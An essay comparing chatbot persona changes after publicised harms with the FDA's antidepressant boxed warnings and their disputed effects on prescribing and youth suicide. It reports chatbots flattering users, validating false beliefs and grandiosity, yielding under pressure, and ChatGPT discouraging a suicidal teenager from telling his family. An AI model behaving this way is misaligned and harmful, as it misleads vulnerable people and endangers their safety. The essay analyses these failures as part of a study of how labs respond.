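# Changing a chatbot's personality after publicised harms: what the antidepressant warnings teach

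## Publicised harms, chatbot personalities and the drug-warning comparison

Since 2025, journalists and lawyers have linked a series of deaths, hospital stays and delusions to long conversations with AI chatbots, especially OpenAI's ChatGPT. Many of the accounts blame the chatbot's personality, saying it was friendly and attentive at any hour and agreed with whatever the person had come to believe. The company behind such a chatbot (a "lab") has to decide whether to change how it treats everyone, including the great majority who came to no harm and some who may have found comfort in it. US drug regulators faced a similar decision two decades ago, when reports of suicidal behaviour in young people taking antidepressants led them to order a prominent warning on every such drug. That warning is the most studied of its kind, and researchers still disagree about part of what followed.

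Some cases of chatbot harm have been described in detail, but the total is hard to count. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, and reported nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. The article discusses Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025. ChatGPT had at times suggested that he call a crisis line, but had also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended.

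Lawsuits followed, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) listed thirteen new complaints from two days in October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general. The state suits range from dangerous medical advice to the collection of children's data. The states also cite some models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to make users dependent. These are allegations, and a count of the cases reporters found doesn't measure how often such things happen.

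### What a persona is and how a lab changes one

A chatbot's persona is the stable manner and character it shows across conversations. A language model first learns from an enormous body of text, which enables it to imitate almost any kind of speaker. A second stage, post-training, settles it on one of them, the helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists some of the methods used in that stage (curated example conversations, rewards based on human feedback, training against a written specification) and treats how reliably the model then stays in character as an open question. Deliberately shaping the assistant's character is called character training. According to *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), the persona affects a model's apparent values and beliefs as well as its surface behaviour, so a lab that sets out to adjust the tone may also change those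 values and beliefs.

Once people are using a chatbot, a lab has four ways to change its persona. Further training changes it most deeply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. Engineers fine-tune the model on examples of ideal responses, then have it write answers to prompts, score the answers with a set of reward signals (correctness, safety and user approval) and update the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The relative weight of those signals shapes the model's character, but nobody can simply predict the result from the procedure. For its update of 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they seem to have made the model so flattering that OpenAI began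 withdrawing the update within three days.

It is quicker to change the system instructions, which the lab places ahead of every conversation, normally out of the user's sight. OpenAI rewrote them as a stopgap late on the Sunday night after the April release. On the Monday it began fully restoring an older version of the model, which took about 24 hours. But the effects of instructions can be hard to predict. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same instruction to be warm throughout. GPT-4o-mini's score on a set of factual questions fell from 0.73 to 0.62. The score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, rose from 0.39 to 0.65 on school mathematics but halved on medical reasoning.

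A lab can also leave the default persona alone and route some conversations, or single messages, to a different model. OpenAI began testing this in September 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system might switch individual messages on sensitive and emotional topics to a model "designed to handle these contexts with extra care". This approach depends on accurate sorting, because a router can miss a dangerous conversation and leave the person in it without that help, or switch too readily and change the persona during an ordinary talk about a bad week. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 system card*, ChatGPT's general router learns partly from which responses users prefer, and similar preference data had already contributed to the April update's flattery.

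The bluntest option is to retire the model that showed the persona, as OpenAI (2026) did with GPT-4o in February 2026.

### Warmth and sycophancy

Accounts of the harms tend to treat warmth and sycophancy as one quality. Warmth is a friendly, caring and emotionally responsive manner. Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user in ways that sacrifice the truth or the user's interests. To see the difference, suppose a man writes to a chatbot that he has hardly slept all week, that he has found an equation that predicts the stock market, and that his brother, who wants him to rest, doesn't understand.

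A warm and truthful reply might be, "A week with so little sleep sounds exhausting, and it must sting that your brother isn't excited too. I don't think the equation does what you hope, though. It fits the months you picked and fails on the others. He's right that you need rest, and the equation will still be here afterwards." A warm and sycophantic reply might be, "I'm so glad you told me. You've seen something the professionals have missed, and it's lonely when the people closest to you can't keep up. Shall we keep going while it's fresh?" A cool and truthful reply might be, "The equation fits only the months you selected and has no predictive value. Lack of sleep impairs judgement, and your brother's advice is sound."

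The praise and the invitation to stay awake are what endanger this man. A cold reply such as "Correct. Your brother is mistaken. Continue." could do the same damage, so a lab that removed only the friendliness would leave him no safer.

Sycophancy is harder to distinguish from empathy in real conversations. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) points out that validating a feeling and paraphrasing what someone has said are ordinary tools of empathy, but can also reinforce a claim that nobody has checked. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) coded messages from conversations of the kind the lawsuits describe. It counted reflective summaries as sycophancy, though good listeners use them too, and these made up 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. In 37.5% of messages, the chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user, which is much harder to defend.

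Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, deal with the overlap by scoring the two qualities separately. Their example is a user who believes the earth is flat and has just been humiliated by his peers for it. A good reply is firm about the shape of the earth and kind about the humiliation. A test that counts any acknowledgement of feelings as a fault pushes models towards what they call the paternalism trap, in which replies are factually right but cold or dismissive. They tested eight widely used models in conversations where a simulated user kept pressing. The models tended to yield under that pressure, and they tended to turn cold when instructed to put accuracy first.

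Warmth and sycophancy are separable in theory, but training a model to be warmer can also make it more sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five models on real conversations after rewriting the chatbot's replies in a warmer style. The warm versions gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 11.9 when the user's message expressed sadness. They were also about 40% more likely to affirm a user's false belief. When the researchers retrained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, the changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. They concluded that the warmth had caused the problems.

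Shi and colleagues dispute this. They rebuilt the training set at about ten times the size and added a version that left the original replies unchanged. Training on this version did roughly as much harm as training on the warm one, and sometimes more. On a test of truthfulness, Llama's score fell from 0.74 to 0.65 with either version. They argue that chatty training data suits exam-like tests badly, whatever its tone. It is unclear why this neutral control and the earlier cold one support different conclusions, though the size of the training set may be part of the reason.

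Their own results don't fully rule out warmth as a cause, either. When the training data matched the tests, most of the losses shrank or disappeared, but models trained to be warm whatever the subject still scored lower on a test of honesty under pressure in all three model families. Llama's score fell from 0.50 to 0.27, compared with 0.42 for a version trained to vary its tone by subject. On a separate test of sycophancy, however, the original Llama sided with the user about 96% of the time. Indiscriminate warmth probably does add to the problem, but much of the sycophancy was there before the warmth training and must have another cause.

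### The antidepressant warnings

A boxed warning is the most prominent warning that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require on a drug label, and its strongest step short of a ban, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Orders Black Box Warning on Antidepressants' Suicide Risks for Children*. In October 2003 the FDA issued an advisory about reports of suicidality (suicidal thoughts and behaviour counted together) among children and adolescents in antidepressant trials. A year later, after its advisers had voted 15 to 8 in favour, it ordered a boxed warning for all antidepressants. Labels carried the warning from 2005, and in May 2007 the FDA moved to extend it to adults aged 18 to 24. The purpose throughout was closer monitoring. The FDA (2004) asked for daily observation by families and frequent contact with the doctor, and a statement in HealthDay's *Tough Warnings Ordered for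 All Antidepressants* said that the label "does not prohibit their use" in the young. Treatment nevertheless declined after the warnings, according to *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024), a systematic review. Researchers still dispute whether suicidal behaviour increased.

The comparison with chatbots is inexact in some ways. A boxed warning informs doctors, who remain free to prescribe, whereas a persona change affects every user directly. The FDA also had placebo-controlled trials, while a lab usually starts from case reports and its own logs. But a lab can reverse a change in about a day. It can also give the new version to a random share of users and compare them with the rest, which no regulator can do with a national warning.

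### Risk, counterfactual and diffuse cost

The 2004 order rested on a combined analysis of 24 trials with over 4,400 young patients. Suicidality occurred in 4% of those on a drug and 2% of those on placebo, and no patient in the trials died by suicide. The drugs therefore doubled the risk in relative terms and raised it by two percentage points in absolute terms, or two more patients in every hundred. The doubling alone doesn't show how common the event was, since a rise from one in a million to two in a million is also a doubling. But even a tiny absolute increase can matter when many people are exposed, because one extra case per million across 800 million users is 800 people. In 2007, Patient Care Online's *Young Adults Included in Antidepressants Black Box Suicide Warnings* quoted Thomas Laughren of the FDA as saying the drug risk was "quite small, but it is real and needs attention".

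Those trials had a placebo group, and press reports don't. The FDA (2003) called reports of suicides among young patients "very difficult to interpret, in the absence of a control group", because depressed people who take no drug also attempt suicide. The reports lack a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the drug. If 1,000 depressed teenagers take a drug and 40 of them show suicidality, the drug's effect depends on how many would have done so without it. If 20 would have, the drug added 20 cases. If 40 would have, it added none, and if 50 would have, it prevented 10. The 40 families could give the same interviews in all three situations. Similarly, when crises fall after a lab makes its chatbot less warm, the effect of the change is the difference between the number of crises that occurred and the number that would have occurred without it.

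A diffuse loss is small for each person, spread over many people and rarely reported. If a chatbot's cooler manner made one conversation a month slightly less useful for each of 10 million people, 120 million conversations a year would be slightly worse. Hardly any would prompt a complaint, and none would make the news.

### Vivid cases and real signals

People judge frequency partly by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this the availability heuristic in *Availability* (1973). In one of their experiments, people heard a list of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. When asked which sex had appeared more often, 80 of 99 participants wrongly chose the one with the more famous names.

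Strong feeling has a related effect. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that when an outcome is frightening enough, people attend to how bad it is and hardly at all to how likely it is. He drew on an experiment in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, which asked participants what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. To avoid losing $20 at the same odds, the answers were $1 and $18. These are small studies of hypothetical choices. They give us a reason to doubt our sense of how common a harm is after we hear a terrible story about it, but not to doubt that the story is true.

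A lab can therefore overreact to a vivid case. It might make its chatbot less warm in every conversation because of a few in which a cooler chatbot would have done no better, and this would hurt people nobody hears from. Critics of the boxed warning think the FDA overreacted in a similar way. A measure aimed at everyone can also miss differences between groups. *New Warnings Proposed for Antidepressants*, the FDA's notice of May 2007, reported no increase in suicidality among adults over 24 and a decrease among patients of 65 and older.

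Ignoring a real signal is just as serious. The public heard about the antidepressant risk partly through scattered reports of sad cases, and trials, some of them unpublished for years, then showed that the risk was real. OpenAI also had a warning before its April 2025 update. Automated tests looked good and the users who tried the new version liked it, but some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and afterwards called that the wrong decision. Going back to the previous version did not solve the problem either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. It was again the default for hundreds of millions of people.

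Lawsuits and headlines put pressure on labs to respond visibly, whether or not the response helps. Labs also have a reason to leave a well-liked persona alone, because changing it could reduce usage. In October 2025, when lawsuits over deaths were already under way, an internal OpenAI memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

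## What the antidepressant warnings did to prescribing and care

### The risk in the trials

In June 2003 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline told the FDA that young patients taking its antidepressant paroxetine had shown more possibly suicidal behaviour in trials than those on placebo. The agency then asked the makers of eight other antidepressants to search their records. *Suicidality in Pediatric Patients Treated With Antidepressant Drugs* (Hammad, Laughren and Racoosin, 2006) describes the full analysis that followed, which was the basis for the 2004 order. It covered 24 trials lasting between 4 and 16 weeks. Sixteen tested the drugs for depression, and the rest for anxiety disorders, obsessive-compulsive disorder or attention deficits.

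Some trial records described events in more detail than others, so the FDA had ten specialists in youth suicide classify 427 case descriptions without knowing who had taken a drug and who a placebo. The specialists judged 260 of them unrelated to suicidality. After further sorting, 89 patients were classified as having clear suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and another 31 had injuries that may or may not have been deliberate.

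The risk ratio, which is the risk on the drug divided by the risk on placebo, was 1.95 for the 89 clear cases, and the data were compatible with values from 1.28 to 2.98. Including the 31 unclear cases raised it to 2.19. The familiar figures of 4% on a drug and 2% on placebo fit this broader count (85 of 2,414 patients against 32 of 2,073). Counting only the clear cases gives about 2.5% and 1.3%, so the absolute increase may be closer to one patient in a hundred than two. Hammad and colleagues estimated one to three in a hundred.

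Hammad and colleagues also give a ratio of 1.66, but it covers only depression trials of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the class that includes Prozac and paroxetine. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020), a defence of the boxed warning, cites an odds ratio of 1.71 across 23 trials. An odds ratio compares odds instead of probabilities, but for events this rare it almost equals the risk ratio, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the gap. The missing trial might explain some of it. Of the FDA's 24 trials, 23 came from drug companies. The other, the publicly funded Treatment for Adolescents With Depression Study, had a risk ratio of 4.62 and was the only trial to show a statistically significant increase by itself.

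Critics of the warning object that these trials were not designed to measure suicidality. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014) make this point in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*. Psychiatric Times' *Reexamining the Link Between Antidepressants and Suicidality in Children and Adolescents* adds that the trials relied on spontaneous reports and had no common definition of suicidal behaviour. A drug that made withdrawn teenagers more talkative could therefore have raised the number of reports without raising the number of events. Hammad and colleagues accept this possibility. In 17 of the trials, clinicians had also filled in depression rating scales with an item on suicide. Patients taking a drug were no more likely to get worse on that item than patients on placebo (a ratio of 0.92), a result Hammad and colleagues found "somewhat troubling".

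Spielmans and colleagues reply that the scales are poor at detecting such events. In the paroxetine trials, reviewers who didn't know which treatment each patient had received found suicide-related events in 3.4% of patients on the drug and 0.9% on placebo, while the scales showed no difference. But this argument assumes that the event reports were right, which the critics doubt. A better reason to believe the signal is that it appeared separately for suicidal thoughts and suicidal behaviour, and was strong in the one publicly funded trial. The drugs probably did cause some additional suicidality in the first months. The trials were too small to show whether the drugs caused deaths, and most excluded young people who were already suicidal.

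### Measuring a change against a projection

The warning reached every doctor in the country, so researchers had no group of untouched patients to compare with. Most of the stronger studies use an interrupted time series instead. They measure an outcome at regular intervals, extend its earlier trend past the date of the warning, and compare what happened with that extension, which serves as the counterfactual. The usual tool is segmented regression, which fits one line to the period before the event and another to the period after it. Ogino and Schmidt (2020), in *Impact of class-level labelling change on prescriptions of antidepressants for adolescents*, a study of Japan, use this equation (with the labels slightly shortened):

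Yₜ = β₀ + β₁ × timeₜ + β₂ × warningₜ + β₃ × time sinceₜ + Eₜ

- Yₜ is the outcome in period t, such as the share of teenagers taking an antidepressant in a given quarter. (Ogino and Schmidt use its logarithm.)
- β₀ is the level at the start of the study.
- β₁ is the existing trend, the amount by which the outcome was already changing in each period.
- "Warning" is 0 before the event and 1 after it, so β₂ is the sudden jump or drop when the warning arrives.
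- "Time since" counts the periods after the event, so β₃ is the change in the trend. The new slope is β₁ + β₃.
- Eₜ is the error, whatever the two lines fail to fit.

The estimated effect at any later date is β₂ plus β₃ times the number of periods since the warning. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 teenagers take an antidepressant at the start, and the number rises by 0.5 each quarter. It reaches 18 in quarter 16, when a warning comes out. Use immediately drops by 3, then grows by only 0.25 a quarter. Eight quarters later, use is 17, but it would have been 22 on the old trend, so the warning has lowered it by 5, or 23%. Comparing the 17 with the 18 at the time of the warning gives a fall of 6%. Both calculations are correct, and much of the dispute about the real warnings comes from people using one or the other.

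The projection depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The method also can't separate the warning's effects from those of other events at about the same time.

### Prescribing in eleven health plans

Lu and colleagues applied this method to the records of 11 US health plans from 2000 to 2010, covering about 7.5 million people at a time. They left out the five quarters from late 2003 to the end of 2004, when the advisories, the order for the boxed warning and most of the news coverage appeared, and compared the periods before and after. They allowed the later trend to curve because antidepressant use didn't follow a straight line.

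By the last quarter of 2006, antidepressant use was below the projected level by 31.0% among adolescents, 24.3% among young adults and 14.5% among older adults, whom the warning did not target. Dividing each absolute gap by the relative gap gives the projected level, and multiplying the absolute gap by the number of members gives a rough estimate of how many fewer people used antidepressants than projected.

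| Age | Projected share taking an antidepressant | Estimated share | Relative gap | Gap in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | 2.25% | 1.55% | −31.0% | about 7,600 |
| 18–29 | 5.01% | 3.79% | −24.3% | about 16,700 |
| 30–64 | 11.21% | 9.59% | −14.5% | about 80,000 |

The relative fall was smallest among the older adults, but they make up about three quarters of the people in the last column because many more of them took antidepressants. If the warning caused the whole fall, most of the people it turned away from the drugs were in an age group in which the FDA had found no added risk. Spillover, the effect on people a measure was not aimed at, would then have reached more people than the intended effect.

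Spielmans and colleagues object that adolescent use changed by less than one percentage point and "basically flatlined (rather than plummeted)". The gap was indeed only 0.70 points, but that is 31% of the projected 2.25%. Their second point is stronger, because part of that 31% is projected growth that didn't happen. Lu and colleagues extended a trend from 15 quarters of data over the next 13, and prescribing might have levelled off in that time anyway. Their narrow margin (29% to 33%) doesn't account for that possibility. But growth usually slows gradually as a market saturates, and the change in these records was abrupt.

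Antidepressant use also fell among the older adults whom Lu and colleagues included as a comparison group. The warning may have affected them too, or something unrelated to it may have been reducing use at every age. If an unrelated cause reduced use by the same proportion in every age group, the warning would account for a fall of about 19% among adolescents.

### Diagnoses, visits and monitoring

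A fall in prescriptions could have been a good result if doctors were watching their patients more closely or offering them other treatment. The systematic review *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* looked for evidence of this. Its lead author, Stephen Soumerai, a professor of population medicine at Harvard, was also the principal investigator of Lu and colleagues' study, so the review and that study are not fully independent. According to Halsey (2024), in *FDA Black-Box Warnings on Antidepressants Linked to Reduced Treatment*, the team screened 1,841 reports, found 34 that examined what followed the warnings, and included 11 of those in the review.

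To be included, a study had to measure abrupt changes in an outcome's trend after the October 2003 advisory or the January 2005 boxed warning. A study that begins after the warning, or has only one or two measurements before it, can't estimate β₁ in the equation and so has no projection to compare with its results. The rule helps avoid mistaking an existing trend for an effect of the warning, but it doesn't rule out the effects of other events at the same time.

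Halsey reports that visits for depression and diagnoses of it fell by 20% to 45% in four studies of more than 12 million children and adolescents. Drug treatment fell by 20% to 50%, a range based on seven studies, according to HealthDay's *Were FDA's 'Black Box' Warnings on Antidepressants a Mistake?* The review also found fewer psychotherapy visits. HMP Global Learning Network's *Increase in Suicidality Associated With FDA Black Box Warning Implementation* notes that in one of the studies, visits for depression fell by almost half in the three years after the boxed warning. The fall in diagnoses is harder to defend than the fall in prescriptions, because the warning was a reason to weigh a drug's risk against the patient's need for it, not to stop looking for depression.

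The FDA wanted closer monitoring. *Suicide in pediatrics*, a review for paediatricians, gives the recommended schedule as a visit every week for the first four weeks of treatment, every other week for the next four, and another at 12 weeks. That is seven visits in about three months. Only one of the 11 studies measured whether this happened. It found that fewer than 5% of young patients had contact with a doctor on that schedule before the warnings, and the share was no higher afterwards. Soumerai and his co-authors advise caution about a conclusion that rests on one study. Very few practices could probably have met such a demanding schedule, so a doctor who went from two visits to four would count as a failure both times. Records of contacts also don't show what the doctor asked, or whether parents watched their children more carefully at home. Still, if the warnings had changed follow-up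 on a large scale, that figure should have risen at least slightly.

### Recovery, and who stopped taking the drugs

Other researchers describe a milder and shorter effect. *Long-Run Trends in Antidepressant Use Among Youths* (2017) used a national household survey of 75,819 children aged 5 to 17. From 2004 to 2007, the share taking an antidepressant was half a percentage point lower than in 2002 and 2003. By 2009 it had recovered to 2.26%, close to the 2003 figure of 2.29%. In the health plans that Lu and colleagues studied, adolescent use also rose somewhat after 2008, but it stayed below its 2004 level through 2010, when the data ended.

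The survey compares use with its level before the warning, not with a projection, and use had been rising before 2003. A return to the 2003 level after six years is therefore a recovery from the drop, but not necessarily a return to the earlier trend. The choice of baseline may also explain some of the conflict over spillover. The survey concluded that there was no spillover because adult use was higher after the warning than before it, but adult use can be higher than it was in 2003 and still be below the earlier trend. That wouldn't explain everything, since Lu and colleagues also saw adult use drop suddenly. People with steady insurance in 11 health plans may simply have behaved differently from the country as a whole.

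It also matters which children stopped. The survey asked parents about their child's difficulties at home, at school and with other people, and divided the children into those with severe impairment and those without. Only the less impaired group had a statistically significant fall in antidepressant use. The estimated effect was −0.16 for that group and −0.10 for the severely impaired children (on the scale of the statistical model), with standard errors of 0.06 and 0.07. These estimates are too close together to show that the groups responded differently, and the severely impaired children may also have lost some treatment, in a sample too small to prove it. The results are therefore weak support for Spielmans and colleagues' conclusion that doctors responded sensibly, by sparing the children who needed the drugs least and continuing to treat the others.

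A study by Valluri and colleagues, which Spielmans and colleagues describe, also supports the more favourable reading. It followed 40,309 young people newly diagnosed with depression between July 2003 and December 2006. After the warning, the share who received an antidepressant within six months fell from 42% to 35%, and the share who received psychotherapy rose from 64% to 67%. The share treated with psychotherapy alone rose from 37% to 44%. Among those with major depressive disorder, the more serious diagnosis, the fall in drug treatment was not significant.

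This finding and the Harvard review's finding of less psychotherapy could both be right, because the percentages are shares of the young people who received a diagnosis, and the review found that diagnoses had become rarer. For example, if 100 young people were once diagnosed and 64 of them had therapy, a 20% fall in diagnoses would leave 80, and 67% of 80 is about 54. Therapy would then have become more common among diagnosed patients but less common among young people overall. The study also has only a few months of data from before the first general advisory, which is too little to establish a trend.

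Both sides agree that prescribing to young people fell for some years, but they differ on whether that was a loss. *Long-Run Trends in Antidepressant Use Among Youths* raises a concern about the later recovery in prescribing, because it may mean that doctors and families had forgotten the risk, and suggests that the FDA update its warning more often. Soumerai and his co-authors want the agency to consider replacing the boxed warning with a routine one. Whether the fall was a loss depends partly on how well the drugs work. A 2007 analysis of 27 trials, summarised by NEJM Clinician, found that for every 100 young people with depression, 11 more improved on a drug than on placebo, and one more showed suicidality. For anxiety disorders other than obsessive-compulsive disorder, 37 more improved. Those figures favour treatment for many patients, though a young person with mild depression may have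 less to gain. At the time of the warning, Prozac was the only antidepressant with FDA approval for depression in children.

### Other countries

Britain acted earlier than the United States and went further. In May 2003 its drug regulator advised against any use of paroxetine in patients under 18. Spielmans and colleagues cite research that found antidepressant prescriptions for young people fell by 40 to 50% between 2003 and 2005. That is more than most American studies found, as one would expect from a stronger measure.

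The warnings' effect is hardly visible in national sales totals. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* (Hernandez, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues, 2012) examined SSRI sales in Britain and the Netherlands from 2000 to 2010. British sales doubled, from 24.7 to 50.1 standard daily doses per 1,000 inhabitants, and Dutch sales rose by two thirds. The researchers used an algorithm to find where the trend changed, without giving it the dates of the warnings. Growth slowed around the two periods of heavy news coverage, in 2003–04 and 2007–08, and picked up again in between. Use among Dutch children and adolescents dipped modestly after the first period and then recovered, while use among those aged 20 to 24 kept falling until 2010. Sales of paroxetine, the drug with the worst publicity, fell the most, while sales of citalopram, another SSRI, grew.

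Hernandez and colleagues say these associations are not causal. British growth had slowed before the first period began, so the warnings can't have started the slowdown. One author worked for GlaxoSmithKline, which had an interest in the answer.

Japan added a warning about young people to antidepressant labels in October 2007, and Ogino and Schmidt found almost the reverse of the intended response. Average monthly prescribing fell only among adult men, from 1,571 to 1,475 per 100,000. It rose from 247 to 295 among males aged 10 to 24, who were part of the warning's target group. But the insurance database they used grew more than fivefold between the two periods, and the average age of its young members rose from about 13 to about 17. Older teenagers are more likely to take antidepressants, so the change in membership could have produced a rise by itself and hidden a fall. The result is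 therefore weak evidence that the warning failed to reduce prescribing to young people, and somewhat better evidence that a warning can affect a group it doesn't mention.

Australia never adopted a boxed warning. Whitely, Raven and Jureidini (2020), in *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians*, report that its regulator had manufacturers reword the leaflets for doctors and patients in 2005, while prominent psychiatrists and mental health organisations publicly disputed the FDA's conclusion. Between 2008 and 2018, the number of antidepressants dispensed per person under 28 rose by about 66%. Part of that increase reflects a change in record-keeping in 2011–12, which added cheap prescriptions to the count. The data also start three years after the new leaflets, so they show only that a milder warning did not prevent long-term growth.

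### Headlines, fear and caution

Critics of the boxed warning usually attribute the American fall to alarming headlines prompted by the FDA's announcements. In their account, the headlines frightened parents and patients and made doctors more cautious, so fewer young people sought help, received a diagnosis or started a drug.

Researchers have measured the news coverage and the later loss of care much better than what happened in between. Lu and colleagues cite an analysis of the coverage that found many stories relied on individual cases and emphasised the danger of the drugs. They quote a New York Times headline from September 2004, "FDA links drugs to being suicidal", which made a small average increase in suicidal thoughts and behaviour sound almost like a property of the drug. The word "suicidality" may have contributed. Soumerai's team argues that readers can easily take it to mean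 that the medicines cause suicide. Insurance records document the shortfall in visits, diagnoses and prescriptions that followed.

Soumerai told Psychiatric News that the warnings caused "fear and stigma, not just among youth but among parents and clinicians". That is a reasonable inference, but his studies didn't measure fear or stigma, which insurance records don't capture. The closest evidence is consumer research, cited in *Long-Run Trends in Antidepressant Use Among Youths*, which found that the boxed warning makes people think of antidepressants as riskier. It is also unclear whether families or clinicians pulled back, because a mother who decides not to book an appointment and a doctor who avoids the subject of depression leave the same gap in the data. The difference matters for repairing the damage, since the mother needs reassurance before she will come in and the doctor needs guidance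 on what to do once she has.

Drug companies may also have responded to the boxed warning, which had to appear in advertisements as well as on labels, by promoting antidepressants less, particularly for the young. Prescribing could then have fallen even if the warning frightened nobody. Lu and colleagues' regression has no term for promotional spending, so it would attribute any such effect to the warning. There is little direct evidence for this explanation, however, and *Long-Run Trends in Antidepressant Use Among Youths* points to an opposite incentive, since companies have a reason to play down a warning that hurts sales.

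It is even harder to tell how much of the fall came from the label and how much from the publicity. Lu and colleagues attribute it to both, writing that "well intended safety warnings became frightening alarms", but their method can't separate causes that arrived in the same months. Two comparisons suggest that publicity mattered. Lu and colleagues found no further abrupt fall in any age group in May 2007, when the FDA moved to extend the warning to young adults without the long run of advisories and headlines of 2003 and 2004. But the FDA also asked doctors and the public then to consider the risks of leaving depression untreated, and those most inclined to avoid the drugs may already have done so. Boxed warnings about drugs for attention deficit disorder in children, and about antipsychotics for patients with Parkinson's disease, did not reduce use either, possibly because there was no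 media campaign about them. Much of the antidepressant warning's effect probably came from publicity, which the FDA could not control as it did the label's wording.

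## Whether the warnings led to more suicide attempts and deaths

Missing out on treatment can itself harm a depressed teenager, but the most serious criticism of the warnings is that some of the young people who went untreated later attempted suicide or died. This criticism is right only if the treatment was protecting the people who lost it, and if enough people lost it to change the figures for a whole population. Researchers have disputed both points since 2007, mostly over how to count suicide attempts and what suicide rates would have been without the warnings.

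### The case for harm

The claim seems to have started with Robert Gibbons and colleagues, who reported in 2007 that youth suicides in the United States had risen between 2003 and 2004 and blamed the warnings. They also found that Dutch youth suicides tended to be higher when antidepressant prescriptions were lower. Spielmans and colleagues counted 612 citations of the paper by late 2019, but think it is weak. The FDA ordered the boxed warning in October 2004, too late to explain most of that year's increase. Gibbons and colleagues ran no statistical test on the American figures. They forecast a further large increase, but the 2005 rate was about the same as in 2004.

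In 2014, Lu and colleagues returned to the question with a much better design. In the 11 health plans where they had measured prescribing, they also counted hospital admissions and emergency visits for poisoning by psychotropic drugs (drugs that act on the mind), as a proxy for suicide attempts. In the last quarter of 2006, these poisonings were 21.7% above the projected level among adolescents (margin of error 4.9% to 38.5%) and 33.7% above it among young adults (26.9% to 40.4%).

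Those percentages refer to small numbers. The table below gives the projected rates and the extra cases, calculated as in the earlier table on prescribing, for groups of about 1.1 million, 1.4 million and 5 million people.

| Age | Projected poisonings per 100,000 | Estimated poisonings per 100,000 | Relative gap | Extra cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | 9.2 | 11.2 | +21.7% | about 22 |
| 18–29 | 11.9 | 15.9 | +33.7% | about 56 |
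| 30–64 | 9.6 | 10.1 | +5.2% (could be zero) | about 25 |

The two younger groups add up to 78 extra cases. Lu and colleagues give about 77, presumably from unrounded figures. The rates are quarterly, so this estimate covers three months. A gap of that size lasting a year would mean about 300 cases. The size is at least believable, because about 7,600 fewer adolescents than projected were taking an antidepressant at the time, and 22 extra poisonings would be about one for every 350 of them.

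Deaths by suicide did not change in any age group in the health plans, so Lu, Penfold and colleagues (2020) looked at the whole country in *Increases in Suicide Deaths Among Adolescents and Young Adults*, using death certificates from 1990 to 2017. They took 1990 to 2002 as the baseline and left out 2003 and 2004. Over the baseline years, the yearly suicide rate fell from 6.4 to 4.2 per 100,000 among people aged 10 to 19, and from 15.1 to 12.3 among those aged 20 to 24. After the warnings, the rates jumped above what the baseline trend predicted, by 0.49 in the younger group and 2.07 in the older one, and by 2017 they had reached 7.2 and 17.0. Assuming the earlier decline would otherwise have continued, the researchers calculated that there were 5,958 excess deaths by 2010 (2,365 in the younger group and 3,593 in the older). They wrote that a single study of this kind can't establish causality.

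The Harvard review, *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, found "marked increases" in poisonings and suicide deaths. According to The Hospitalist, three of the review's 11 studies support this. All three showed flat or falling trends before the warnings and abrupt increases after them, and none of the 11 showed a decline in attempts or suicides. But three studies aren't many, and two of them are probably Soumerai's own work with Lu.

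### The dispute over the proxy

Lu and colleagues counted poisonings because the direct record of suicide attempts was unreliable. Hospitals can add a code to a patient's file to show how an injury happened and whether it was deliberate, but the health plans' use of these codes was uneven and changed over the years. If hospitals had begun to fill in the code more often, attempts would have appeared to rise.

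In the validation study that Lu and colleagues cited, psychotropic poisonings had a sensitivity of 38.3% as a proxy for suicide attempts, meaning that they captured 38.3% of true attempts. Their positive predictive value was 79.7%, meaning that 79.7% of the poisonings were attempts. Out of 1,000 suicide attempts, the proxy would catch 383 and miss 617. It would flag 481 cases in all, about 98 of which were not attempts.

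Seven critical letters followed in the BMJ, which had published the study. An editor, Peter Doshi, described them in the journal's *Antidepressants, FDA warnings, and suicide under the microscope . . . again* (2014). The most awkward for Lu and colleagues came from Catherine Barber, Deborah Azrael and Matthew Miller, who denied that the proxy was a good measure of suicide attempts. Two of the three had co-written the validation study, according to Spielmans and colleagues. The letter also cited five other sources of evidence, none of which showed an increase in attempts or suicides among young people as prescribing levelled off.

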